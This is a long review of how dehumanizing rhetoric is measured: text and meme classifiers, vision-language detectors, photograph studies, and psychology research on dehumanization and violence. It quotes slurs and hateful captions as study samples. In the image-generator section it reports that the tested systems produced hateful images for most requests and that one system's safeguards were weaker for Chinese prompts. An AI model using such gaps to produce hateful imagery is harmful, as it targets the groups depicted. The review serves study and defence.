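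The models also transferred between English and German. A Llama model trained only on German posts did about as well on English posts as one trained on English, and vice versa. For explicit mechanistic dehumanization, the model trained on English did better on German posts than the one trained on German, probably because only 233 German posts were of that type. But English and German are closely related and the posts came from the same two platforms, so this is weak evidence that the models would transfer to Amharic or Burmese.

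The researchers read the errors that most of the fine-tuned models shared. The models could usually tell whether an animal word was literal or an insult, and they correctly did not flag a post explaining that earthworms are neither male nor female. They often missed sexual objectification, and they had trouble with words like "scum", which literally name objects but which annotators treated as "subhuman". In the implicit categories, they also had trouble with posts that repeated an insult in order to reject it, such as one that called a group "brainless sheep" and then said they weren't like that at all. Engelmann's annotators had decided not to count passages that merely retell how someone dehumanized another person. That rule is sensible, but a model can only apply it if it recognizes the retelling.

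Some posts also require knowledge that training on general examples won't supply. For example, Engelmann's dataset contains an attack on "Newslime", and an annotator has to know that Gavin Newsom was governor of California to see that the writer is comparing him to slime.

### Newer models and ordinary posts

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the test posts used by Saffari and colleagues or by Assenmacher and colleagues. Better models would probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as taking a threat for dehumanization, but they can't remove the error that comes from people disagreeing about the labels.

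The closest evidence comes from *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech survey about 5,990 online comments. The models ranked the comments from mild to hateful in nearly the same order as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But they were much less willing than people to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. Relative to the other questions, people were also readier than the models to say that a comment dehumanized its target.

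The models also made poor use of the five possible answers. On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes a more extreme comment than moving from "disagree" to "neutral". For the dehumanization question, these steps were out of order, so some answers carried little information. Human raters had trouble with the steps too, and the human scale reduces the question to yes or no. Model ratings of dehumanization from 0 to 4 should probably be reduced in the same way.

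In a further test of 33 models on 70 comments, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to rate comments as less hateful (*r* = 0.52). If an organization upgraded its model halfway through a year, measured dehumanization could therefore fall even if people's posts did not change. *Rating the Raters* measures how the models differ from human raters but does not report their accuracy at flagging dehumanizing comments.

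Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, used a model to label 2.86 million posts from the 2024 American election campaign for six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanization. Two trained annotators labeled a sample, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement much like alpha). The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an average F1 score of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 with the final labels. That kappa is close to the one between the two annotators, but the test was easier because the researchers had dropped the posts on which the annotators could not settle. These scores are averages over all six kinds, so those for dehumanization alone may be higher or lower.

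F1 is also misleading for Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in the comparison. The model flagged nearly every post, so it caught 98 percent of the positive ones and had an F1 score of 0.60. Its kappa was only 0.01, which means its answers were practically unrelated to the labels.

Their definition of dehumanization also differs. Their example of it is the 2024 claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's dogs and cats. The claim doesn't compare anyone to an animal, and Vidgen and colleagues would probably have labeled it derogation. Their example of mere negative evaluation calls migrants criminals and rapists, which Assenmacher and colleagues would count as implicit dehumanization because it denies migrants morality.

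All of these test sets contain a far higher share of dehumanizing posts than a random sample from a platform would. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested existing classifiers on representative samples of tweets, where hateful posts are rare. It covers hate speech in general, including dehumanization. The researchers scored each classifier by average precision. The classifier ranks all the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and the researchers average the precision at each position where a hateful tweet appears. If the only two hateful tweets were ranked first and tenth, the precisions would be 1/1 and 2/10, and the average would be 0.6.

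The best classifier for French had an average precision of 0.31, and the best one for the United States had 0.07. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same tweets to choose the best classifier for each place and to score it. Dehumanizing posts are rarer than hateful ones, so they should be even harder to find in an ordinary stream of posts. A newer language model might do much better, but a score of 0.85 on a test where half the posts are dehumanizing doesn't show how well it would do on an ordinary stream.

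### Classifiers built for a war

One of the highest scores for detecting dehumanization comes from a narrower task, a study of how Russian Telegram posts described Ukrainians (Burovova and Romanyshyn, 2024). According to Assenmacher and colleagues, Burovova and Romanyshyn labeled 4,111 sentences as dehumanizing or not, and labeled 478 sentences in more detail to separate denial of uniquely human traits from denial of human nature. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.85 at classifying sentences as dehumanizing or not.

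A model for one target group, one language and one war has less to learn than one that must cover many groups, from pensioners to Republicans. The people writing the posts also share a political setting, so a phrase that would be ambiguous elsewhere may have a settled meaning. The drawback for early warning is that people must first label posts from the conflict, and by the time there are thousands of sentences to label, the rhetoric has already spread.

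A classifier trained on one side's posts also leaves out the other side. *Dehumanisation in Russian and Ukrainian Telegram in 2022* (Chernenko, 2025) labeled posts from 185 leading channels in both languages as dehumanizing, neutral or borderline. Each side dehumanized the other. The language in Russian channels seemed strategic and drew on historical grievances, while in Ukrainian channels it came from bloggers and community leaders and seemed to be a reaction to events. If so, a monitor that only counted flagged posts would not distinguish an invaded population's anger from an invader's propaganda. The "borderline" label is a good idea either way because it keeps doubtful posts visible instead of forcing a majority vote on them.

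*The Rhetoric of Atrocity* (Bedemariam, 2026), a psychology dissertation at the University of Maryland, takes a similar approach to the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Bedemariam collected tweets containing ethnic slurs and words connected with the conflict, then fine-tuned HateBERT to sort them into ten categories based on a legal theory of speech that accompanies atrocities. In a second study, members of the Tigrayan diaspora rated how much anger, fear, disgust and sense of threat some of the tweets caused. Direct calls for violence and dehumanizing metaphors provoked the strongest reactions, while reactions to economic insults were fairly mild.

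Bedemariam takes the match between the categories and the ratings as support for the taxonomy, and it does support the claim that the categories differ in ways that matter to the people the tweets target. It is weaker evidence for early warning, because the raters belonged to the group under attack. A tweet's effect on the risk of violence depends on how it affects the people who might carry out or condone that violence, and the study did not ask them. The dissertation also appeared more than three years after the war ended.

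HateBERT is also limited by its English training text, since much of the relevant material was in other languages. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that Tigrinya, spoken by about 10 million people, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has minimal datasets, tools and models for detecting abuse.

Fluent speakers can also miss a dehumanizing reference if they haven't followed the propaganda behind it. For the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* (2025), annotators who knew the conflict reviewed posts from the Tigray war. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes their disagreement over an Amharic post that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". To see it as genocidal, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans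 cockroaches. One annotator, who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout, did not recognize the reference. Another, who had been studying and archiving material about the war from the diaspora, did.

The post names no group and does not contain "they" or "those." Assenmacher and colleagues considered only posts that mentioned a possible target in one of these ways, so even an English version would not have reached their annotators or classifiers.

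## Can dehumanization be measured in pictures and memes?

Pictures can dehumanize people in three main ways. An artist can draw them as animals or monsters, as Nazi propagandists drew Jews as rats and octopuses. A photographer can show them as a crowd without faces. Or someone can add a caption to a harmless picture, such as "They breed in the dark" over a photograph of a northern family at dinner. Measures that work only on text would miss the first two, and probably the third as well, because the caption doesn't name the group.

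Psychologists have studied how people respond to ape imagery and crowd photographs. Computer scientists have mostly studied memes (pictures with text that people copy and pass around), and they usually treat dehumanization as one type of hate.

### Ape imagery

*Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) tested whether Americans still associate Black people with apes, a comparison that racists long used to justify slavery and violence. In the first study, 121 male Stanford undergraduates were shown images for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. A third saw Black faces, a third White faces and a third a meaningless drawing. They then watched blurred drawings of animals sharpen over 41 frames, at half a second per frame, and pressed a key when they recognized the animal. On average, students recognized apes after 20.2 frames if they had been shown Black faces, 22.8 if they had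 been shown the meaningless drawing and 26.2 if they had been shown White faces. The pattern was the same for White and non-White students and did not depend on their scores on a racism questionnaire.

Two further studies, with 58 and 49 White male students, tested the association in the other direction. After flashes of ape drawings, students noticed a dot sooner where a Black face had just been than where a White or Asian face had been. Few people seem to be aware of the association. In a fourth study, of 65 students, 9 percent said they knew of a stereotype that Black people are like apes, while 94 percent knew of one that Black people are violent.

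The fifth study deals most directly with violence. Goff and colleagues flashed either ape words or big-cat words at 115 White male students, then showed them a video of police beating a suspect. Students who believed the suspect was Black rated the beating as more justified after ape words (3.88 on a seven-point scale) than after big-cat words (2.90). Among students who believed he was White, the ratings did not differ significantly (2.86 after ape words and 3.13 after big-cat words).

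This is evidence that the association matters, but the study used words, so it does not show how a racist cartoon affects people who see it. The last study, of newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia murder defendants, also used text. Newspapers had used more ape-related words about Black defendants whom juries sentenced to death than about those whom juries spared (12.7 against 6.2 on average). The word list includes "hunt", "trap" and "net", which are common in crime reporting. The researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, but a gruesome case could still lead to both more of these words and a death sentence. The samples were also narrow, with only seven Black participants in the first study and none in the later experiments.

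### Photographs of crowds

University of Queensland researchers studied front-page images of asylum seekers in two Australian newspapers. According to The Conversation's *Friday essay: worth a thousand words – how photos shape attitudes to refugees*, 42 percent showed large groups, and only 2 percent showed individuals with clearly recognizable faces. Coverage in Britain followed a similar pattern. An LSE (2017) blog post describes a count of all 299 photographs of Syrian refugees that three British news sites published in the week after September 2, 2015. CNN International was an exception, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Dehumanizing Visual Portrayals of Refugees*, because its photographs created an emotional connection with the people in them.

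Government restrictions limited editors' choice of the Australian pictures. A defense official told a Senate inquiry that the defense minister had instructed personnel, "Don't humanize the refugees." In 2011 the immigration department adopted a policy barring journalists from showing asylum seekers' faces, which it said protected their identity. A low count of faces may therefore reflect an editor's attitude, a government's control of access, or a wish to protect people from persecution.

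A team of psychologists tested how crowd photographs affect viewers in ten studies with 3,951 European participants. They sorted prize-winning photographs of refugees into those showing small groups (up to eight people with recognizable faces) and those showing large groups (more than eight people without recognizable faces). In the first study, 466 participants rated how likely refugees were to feel various emotions, looked at 25 photographs of one kind, and rated the emotions again. Those who saw large groups attributed fewer secondary emotions to refugees afterwards, the usual sign of infrahumanization. The effect was statistically significant (*p* = .036), but it explained only about 1 percent of the variation that the control variables did not explain.

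In the second study, with 452 participants, the effect appeared only for photographs taken at sea. It did not appear in a similar study of photographs of natural disaster survivors, so the effect of showing a crowd seems to depend on who is in it.

The political results were somewhat stronger. In a study of 696 people, those who saw photographs of large groups were less willing to sign a petition for refugees and more willing to support one against them. In another study, 443 participants chose between computer-generated faces as if voting for a leader, and seeing large groups shifted their choices slightly toward dominant, untrustworthy-looking faces (*p* = .047). But the photographs did not reliably change ratings of refugees' emotions in either study. In a further study of 840 people, large groups made viewers feel less pity, which suggests that the effect on voting came from the viewers'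 own feelings.

The psychologists did not preregister the studies, and several results only just reached significance, so the effects need replication. The two sets of photographs differed in both the number of people and how visible their faces were, so the experiments cannot show which difference matters. A program that counts faces and one that measures their size might therefore be tracking different causes.

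### Counting faces by machine

Human coders sorted the photographs in the experiments, but a program could do much of this work. A face detector draws a box around each face it finds, so the program can count the faces and calculate the share of the picture each one fills. In a photograph of 1,500 by 1,000 pixels, a face of 200 by 250 pixels fills 3.3 percent of the frame. In a photograph of a crowded deck that size, the largest face might be 15 by 20 pixels, or 0.02 percent. A researcher could classify a photograph as showing a crowd if it has more than eight people and no face fills more than, say, 0.1 percent of it.

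As with the text measures, the useful figure is the difference between groups in the same newspaper. If 60 of 150 photographs of northerners show crowds (40 percent) and 30 of 200 photographs of southerners do (15 percent), the gap is 25 percentage points.

Face counts alone would still fail on some of the best-known images. The aerial photograph of the *Tampa*, the ship that rescued 438 people near Christmas Island in 2001, showed refugees sitting in rows on the deck with no faces visible. A face detector would return zero, as it would for an empty deck, so the program also needs to detect bodies. Face counts would also wrongly score a page of police mug shots as humanizing, because every face is large and clear.

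### When the caption makes the comparison

To analyze captioned pictures, a program has to combine image and text. One common tool is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of pictures and captions. It turns both into vectors, so that a picture's vector lies close to that of a sentence describing it. A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of a picture and the phrase "a person drawn as a rat", or train a classifier on the joined vectors of a meme's picture and caption.

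A simple classifier of this kind cannot handle the hardest memes. Suppose there are two pictures, a northern family and some rats in a cellar, and two captions, "They breed in the dark" and "Northerners sit down to dinner". The family with the first caption is dehumanizing, and so are the rats with the second. The other two combinations are harmless. A logistic regression on joined vectors gives each meme a score of

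*s* = *p*(picture) + *c*(caption),

where *p* and *c* are the contributions of the two parts. The two dehumanizing memes together contain the same pictures and captions as the two harmless ones, so the totals of their scores are equal. Both dehumanizing memes therefore cannot score above a threshold while both harmless ones score below it. To get all four right, a model has to let the caption change what the picture means.

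Facebook's researchers built the dataset for *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) to include memes that become harmless when the picture or the caption changes. They listed dehumanization, meaning comparison with non-human things such as animals or objects, as one of the major types of attack. For the *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes*, Mathias, Nie and colleagues (2021) had professional moderators label the hateful memes with seven types of attack. Dehumanizing, defined as "Explicitly or implicitly describing or presenting a group as subhuman", was the most common type, found in 1,318 of the 3,007 hateful training memes. The moderators' agreement on the types was fair (alpha 0.66).

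The best system for identifying the type of attack had an ROC-AUC of 0.913. It applied logistic regression to CLIP vectors for the picture and several sets of vectors for the text. A text-only model scored 0.881, slightly above a standard image-and-text model (0.873). *Racist or Sexist Meme?* (2021), which uses the same kind of pipeline, reports 0.97 for the type of attack.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a baseline that labeled every meme "not hateful" got 0.72 instead of the usual 0.5. That figure can be reproduced by pooling all eight labels (the seven types of attack and "not hateful") into one list of 8,000 yes-or-no decisions for the 1,000 test memes. A program could then score about 0.83 without looking at any test meme, by ranking the labels by how common they were in the training set. The best system scored 0.913, so looking at the memes added about 0.08.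 The pooled score also doesn't show how well any system recognized dehumanization.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written instruction, so a researcher can give them a definition of dehumanization instead of training a classifier. *ExPO-HM* (2025) asks such a model to choose one or more of the same seven types of attack.

In *AHA-Memes*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 Arabic memes from four social platforms. Of the 1,850 hateful ones, 347 were dehumanizing and 1,007 were mocking. They found that vision-language models with further training did best at separating hateful memes from harmless ones, that much of the useful information was in the text, and that identifying the type of hate remained difficult. However, the researchers had discarded every meme without text, which biases the results toward text and excludes images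 such as a wordless drawing of a group as rats.

The *ArGuard Shared Task* (2026) uses these memes and scores systems by their average F1 across ten equally weighted labels. Only 17 of the 5,000 memes call for a group's exclusion. If the blind test of 500 memes has the same proportions, it contains about 35 dehumanizing memes and two that call for exclusion, so a tenth of the final score would depend on two memes.

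The most relevant recent test is *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), which used image generators to recreate 65 hateful scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or the toy character Labubu in place of the people. Of the original scenes, 35 came from the forum 4chan and 30 from Wikimedia Commons. The study then ran five detectors on 4,370 of the resulting hateful images. GPT-5.5 performed best, catching 73.9 percent. About one image in ten was missed by all five detectors.

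The researchers also tried a longer prompt that described the ways hateful content can appear and asked the model to consider whether the scene would be hateful if its characters were human. The table gives the percentage of hateful images caught in a test set of 3,495 images.

| Detector | Definition only | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 66.9 | 81.4 |
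| Q16, a CLIP-based classifier | 56.9 | takes no prompt |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8 | 62.2 |
| LlavaGuard, a safety model | 28.8 | 64.4 |

Stronger models were available by late 2026 and might miss fewer images. Chu and colleagues suggest that the detectors rely on human features. In one pair of images, Q16 gave an anti-Asian caricature a score of 0.734 when the subject was human and 0.342 when it was a cat. The example is persuasive, but they chose it because Q16 had failed on it, so it does not show how often detectors miss images for this reason.

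Two remedies worked much better than a longer prompt. In the first, a model describes the picture, a second step rewrites the description with people in place of animals, and a third step judges the result. This caught 92.7 percent of the hateful images, with 3 false alarms among 3,650 harmless ones. In the second, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on similar images. It caught 97.2 percent but raised roughly 50 false alarms, judging by its F1 score of 0.979. In a feed of 100,000 pictures with 100 hateful ones, the three-step method would raise about 80 false alarms and the trained model about 1,300, but the three-step method would miss four or five more hateful pictures.

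Both figures are probably optimistic because most of the harmless test images showed everyday or positive scenes, with few difficult cases such as satirical cartoons or museum posters. GPT-5.5's scores imply that it raised almost no false alarms either.

The three-step method also removes the comparison with animals, which a measure of animalistic dehumanization should detect. The method works when an animal disguises a human stereotype. But if a cartoon shows northerners as rats in a cellar, the rewritten version shows people in a cellar, which might not be hateful at all. A monitor would have to record the comparison before the method removes it.

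### Jokes, local codes and mass production

A picture often looks the same whether its publisher endorses or condemns it, whereas a writer can put an insult in quotation marks to reject it. A racist poster on Wikimedia Commons is a historical document, but the same file posted under a news story about the group it depicts may be an attack. A detector that receives only the image must classify both uses the same way.

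Humor causes similar trouble. The most common hateful label in the Arabic memes was mocking, and the most common harmless ones were sarcasm and humor, so annotators often had to tell hateful jokes from harmless ones. Three trained native speakers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 for whether a meme was hateful and 0.75 for the type of hate. But Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on only 74 percent of meme labels, and Americans and Indians on 67 percent. High agreement within one culture therefore does not mean that people from another would label the memes the same way.

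Understanding some images takes knowledge that a general model may lack. A national flag beside an ordinary proverb can be a sectarian insult to people who know the history. Chu and colleagues drew their stereotypes mainly from English-language communities, so their results provide little evidence about codes used elsewhere. A globally popular symbol can also be too new for a model to recognize, as when Chu and colleagues asked image generators for Labubu and some drew Labrador dogs.

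Image generators also make it easy to produce such pictures in bulk. The systems Chu and colleagues tested produced 12,584 hateful images from 14,250 requests, a rate of 88 percent. The most restrictive system, GPT Image 2, still produced them for at least two thirds of requests in each task. It produced images for 77 percent of the Chinese text prompts but only 56 percent of the English ones, which suggests that its safeguards were weaker in Chinese.

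Image generators weaken any measure that counts images, because one person using them could cause a rise. Removing copies would help less than it used to. Kmainasi and colleagues discarded near-duplicates by comparing image vectors, but if someone generated the same hateful scene with a fox and then with a rabbit, in different poses, the two versions would probably count as separate pictures. Views are a better guide to exposure than the number of images. Chu and colleagues describe a TikTok image of a gorilla in a pink wig, mocking Black women, that reached 3.9 million views before it was removed.

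### What a valid measure would need

Nobody appears to have published a validated measure of how dehumanizing a picture is. Psychologists' picture-based tests measure how viewers respond. Vaes and colleagues describe one in which a doll's or animal's face gradually turns into a human one and participants press a key when it looks human. In another, researchers turn pictures upside down, which normally makes people, but not objects, harder to recognize. Pictures of sexually objectified women were no harder to recognize upside down, as if viewers were processing the women as objects.

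These tests could help validate a program's scores. A researcher would prepare pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same crowd from near and far, the same scene with people and with rats, or the same photograph with two captions. Different viewers would see each version and rate the target group. A valid score should be higher for the version that leads viewers to rate the group as less human. This should hold across different kinds of measures, such as the Ascent of Man slider and ratings of secondary emotions. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

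The score must also have divergent validity, meaning it measures more than dislike or distress. A photograph of a starving child is painful to look at but may increase a viewer's sense of the child's humanity, so a score based on unpleasant content would fail this test.

Asking people to rate the pictures themselves would not be enough. In the refugee experiments, participants judged photographs taken at sea to be more humane portrayals than those taken on land. Yet the photographs that reduced the emotions viewers attributed to refugees were those of large groups at sea. Nearly all the meme research relies on annotators, who could therefore label the more dehumanizing images as more humane. The viewers should also come from the audience the pictures are meant to persuade, in more than one country, since the effects in those experiments depended on the group pictured and may depend on the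 viewers too.

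## Does dehumanization lead to violence, or only express dislike?

A valid measure of dehumanization has to capture something other than dislike, and some psychologists and philosophers doubt that dehumanizing language expresses much else. In their view, someone who calls the northerners rats knows that they are people and is using the worst word available. If they are right, a program that finds such language is detecting hostility, but from a smaller set of words than a general hostility detector would use.

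### The skeptics' case

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) collects objections to the hypothesis, several of which come from the philosopher Kate Manne, the psychologist Paul Bloom and Johannes Lang, who studies collective violence. One objection is that perpetrators of atrocities humiliate their victims in public and force them to watch one another die, whereas people who kill rats don't humiliate them to warn other rats. Manne concludes that such perpetrators recognize their victims as human, at least implicitly.

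Another objection is that propaganda also accuses its targets of things only people can do, such as crime and treason. In 1939 the Nazi writer Hermann Esser described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, and in the same text as swindlers, thieves, beggars and deceivers. Over argues that such accusations put a group in danger because they make it look both threatening and responsible for its actions.

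Over also points out that seeing a creature as less than human does not by itself lead anyone to harm it. People give money to protect pandas, and Hitler adored his dogs. Comparing people to animals is not always an insult, either. Propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.

On Over's alternative account, propagandists use animal slurs because a single word can carry several bad associations. "Enemy" presents a group as a threat, while "louse" also presents its members as contaminating, low in status and all alike. The choice of animal also suggests how the group should be treated, as Mendelsohn and Budak noted of metaphors for immigrants, so the spread of vermin metaphors could be a warning sign even if nobody takes them literally.

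### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The theories of Kelman and Bandura assume that people hold back from violence because they think it is wrong. But much violence seems right to those who commit it. Avengers, vigilantes and voters who favor the death penalty believe that the victim deserves to suffer, and this kind of punishment requires a victim who can understand and feel it. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) tested whether dehumanization matters only for instrumental violence, in which people harm someone to get something else. The paper defined dehumanization narrowly, as seeing less of a mind in the victim.

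In the first of the five experiments, 187 participants gave their opinion of either sweatshop goods and animal experiments or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. They then rated the victims' capacity to plan, suffer, love and hate. People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of harming them (*r* = −.39), but approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much of a mind people saw in them (*r* = −.01). The second experiment asked 101 people about drone strikes. Approval was higher among people who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians who would die as a side effect (*r* = −.34), but not among those who saw less humanity in the terrorists being targeted (*r* = .11).

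The third experiment changed the description of the victim. Its 363 participants imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read about John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure, and others read only about "a man". For money, people were more willing to hurt the man (4.64) than John (3.90). As punishment, they were about equally willing to hurt either (4.04 and 4.13).

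In the fourth experiment, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money afterwards rated him as less human than people who had not imagined it (3.91 against 4.46). In the fifth, people who imagined punishing a stranger with few human qualities rated him as having more of those qualities. Dehumanization can therefore result from imagining harm as well as cause it.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the paper's title implies. In the thumb experiment, the difference between the two motives was only marginally significant (*p* = .086). The description "a man" also withholds information without denying that he has a mind. About 50 people rated the terrorists, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.2 to .4. The entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication,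 published in 2024, but does not identify which experiment it repeated.

If the distinction holds, it is a problem for measures that count words about thinking and feeling. Such words might become rarer around the target group before an expulsion that clears land for settlers, but more common before a massacre that its perpetrators regard as justice, because the propaganda would be full of the group's plots and malice.

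### What an animal slur does to its readers

In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, people were harsher toward a group described as an "animalistic, rotten bunch" than toward one described as perceptive and understanding. Either the insult or the praise could explain the difference, and "rotten" is insulting even without the comparison to animals. Enock and Over (2023) designed a better-controlled test in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*.

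The researchers ran two experiments, each with 208 people in Britain. Participants read ten quotations from voters about each of two invented political parties. For one party, seven of the quotations contained an animal slur, such as "they are vermin" or "those snakes". For the other, the quotations were equally unenthusiastic but had no slurs. They varied which party got the slurs, which set of sentences contained them and which party came first.

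Participants then answered four questions about harming each party, such as whether they would sign a petition to dissolve it or support limits on its funding. A few slurs about a fictional party raised the average answer from 47.3 to 58.2 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, and from 42.0 to 50.6 in the second.

To find out why, Enock and Over asked the first group to rate each party on 20 traits and the second group to rate it on 12 emotions. Half the items were uniquely human and half were shared with animals, and each half included both desirable and undesirable items. For example, "cultured" is uniquely human and desirable, while "corrupt" is uniquely human and undesirable. Slurs lowered ratings for desirable items and raised them for undesirable ones, whether or not the items were uniquely human.

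Participants endorsed more harm the more their view of a party's character worsened. In the first experiment, changes in perceived desirable traits explained 55 percent of the variation in harm endorsed, and changes in undesirable traits explained 48 percent. Changes in uniquely human traits explained almost none. Enock and Over conclude that slurs work by making a group seem bad, not less human.

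That conclusion depends on how Enock and Over measured humanness. The uniquely human traits include "civilized", "cultured" and "sophisticated" along with "corrupt", "arrogant" and "controlling". If a slur lowers the rating for "civilized" by 10 points and raises the rating for "corrupt" by 10, the average stays the same and they record no dehumanization. Yet under Haslam's model, civility is one of the first things that animalistic dehumanization denies people. The slurs did lower the ratings for the uniquely human virtues. Skeptics read this as plain dislike, while defenders can read it as denying people the admirable side of being human. Enock and Over acknowledge that slurs may dehumanize in ways that these two scales miss, and they did not use a direct measure such as the Ascent of Man slider.

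The experiments also did not compare dehumanizing slurs with other insults. Readers saw either "vermin" or no insult at all, so "crooks" might have had the same effect. Enock and Over call for that comparison, which is the one a detector's designer most needs. The experiments also measured only support for political penalties, and a reader who would cut a party's funding may be far from condoning an attack on its members.

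### The defenders' replies

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, say Over attacks a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that Over mostly objects to an exaggerated version of the theory, but credit Over with raising questions the field needed to address.

The main reply is that dehumanization comes in degrees. If so, a guard who humiliates a prisoner can know that the prisoner feels shame and still regard him as less than fully human. On this view, the accusations in Esser's text are consistent with its talk of parasites, because portraying a group as criminal by nature also denies it full humanity.

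The same idea helps explain violence that seems righteous to its perpetrators. Portraying a group as depraved and incapable of change makes force seem the only remedy, so dehumanization can make killing look like a duty. But a theory that treats both "they feel nothing" and "they are scheming against us" as dehumanizing seems hard to disprove. In *Reply to Fincher et al.* (2018), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham defend their narrow definition for a similar reason. They also report that their critics accept the basic finding that failing to see a victim's mind makes it easier to harm them for gain, while harming them for moral reasons may require seeing it.

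Defenders have some evidence that dehumanization and dislike can occur separately. Some European colonizers felt warmly toward indigenous people while believing that they lacked a rational soul. In a study that Landry and colleagues cite, people in several national samples felt colder toward high-status foreign groups than toward their own, but rated the foreign groups as equally or more human. In their 2026 review, Vaes and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sorted children aged three to six into arbitrary groups. The children liked the other group less from the start, but only those who had begun to understand that other people can hold false beliefs also rated it as less human.

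Dehumanization correlates with disgust, anger and contempt less strongly than those emotions correlate with one another. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) reports three studies of how people view criminals, in which correlations ranged from .21 to .37 between dehumanization and the three emotions, and from .49 to .80 among the emotions themselves.

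Vaes and colleagues concede that Over exposed a weakness in trait measures, because a short list of traits can always leave out the ones that would have reversed the result. They propose asking each participant how typical each trait is of the group and how human it is. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the person's score. Someone who thinks jealousy is very human and very typical of northerners would therefore get a higher score for humanizing them, even though jealousy is unpleasant. In a 2023 replication, Vaes applied this method to traits from an earlier study by Enock and colleagues and found that people dehumanized other groups even after accounting for prejudice.

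### Entering both in one model

The largest attempt to answer this question is a meta-analysis by Landry and colleagues, which combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants in total. It covered only blatant dehumanization. Nearly half of its 88 source records came from the team's own earlier work, though the results held when they removed their unpublished data.

Support for violence correlated at .35 with dehumanization and at .16 with dislike, while dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at .40. These three numbers are enough to estimate what each would predict if the other stayed constant. For dehumanization (*D*), dislike (*L*) and support for violence (*V*), the standardized coefficient is

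β*_D_* = (*r_DV_* − *r_LV_* × *r_DL_*) / (1 − *r_DL_*²) = (.35 − .16 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .34.

Swapping the roles of *D* and *L* gives (.16 − .35 × .40) / .84, or .02, for dislike. Landry and colleagues pooled the correlations jointly and got .30 for dehumanization and .04 for dislike, whose confidence interval includes zero (−.09 to .15). So among people who dislike a group equally, those who dehumanize it more are more likely to support violence against it, while dislike is almost unrelated to support for violence once dehumanization is held constant.

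The measure of dislike is the weak point. In 63 percent of cases it was general negative feeling, usually a rating of how warm or cold the participant felt, whereas skeptics have something much stronger in mind. General negative feeling correlated with support for violence at only .09, compared with .25 for intense emotions such as hatred and anger and .33 for prejudiced attitudes. Putting .33 into the formula in place of .16 gives .26 for dehumanization and .23 for dislike. This estimate is rough, because prejudice probably correlates with dehumanization at more than .40, but it suggests that the near-zero figure for dislike came partly from poor measurement.

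Dehumanization was most strongly related to support for violence when the target was a wartime enemy or had broken a moral rule. Rai and colleagues expected no relationship in these cases, which suggests that the two teams are measuring different things and calling both dehumanization. The relationship was also stronger for killing (.37) than for minor harm such as hitting or kicking (.13), although the overall test for differences by severity was not significant.

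Ninety-seven percent of the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany. None of these countries was close to mass violence at home when researchers surveyed its people.

### Surveys in four conflicts

Landry and colleagues then surveyed 3,773 people in places where violence was under way or a serious threat. This time they also measured hatred, contempt, anger and disgust, and asked how immoral and how stupid respondents thought the target group was. To measure support for violence, they asked Russians and Ukrainians whether they supported war crimes, such as executing prisoners, and Israelis and Palestinians whether they supported killing everyone on the other side. They asked Indian Hindus and Muslims milder questions about killing the other religion's extremists.

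The researchers also asked people who had rated the target group 70 or lower on the 100-point slider whether they meant the rating literally or as a metaphor for some other attitude. In the table, β is the relationship between dehumanization and support for violence after accounting for all the measures of dislike.

| Who rated whom | β | Rated the group 70 or lower | Of those, meant it literally |
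|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and pedophiles | .36 | 55% | 58% |
| Russians on Ukrainians | .25 | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians on Russians | .40 | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis on Palestinians | .31 | 38% | 54% |
| Palestinians on Israelis | .35 | not reported | not asked |
| Indian Hindus on Muslims | .14 | 20% | 56% |
| Indian Muslims on Hindus | .25 | 13% | 56% |

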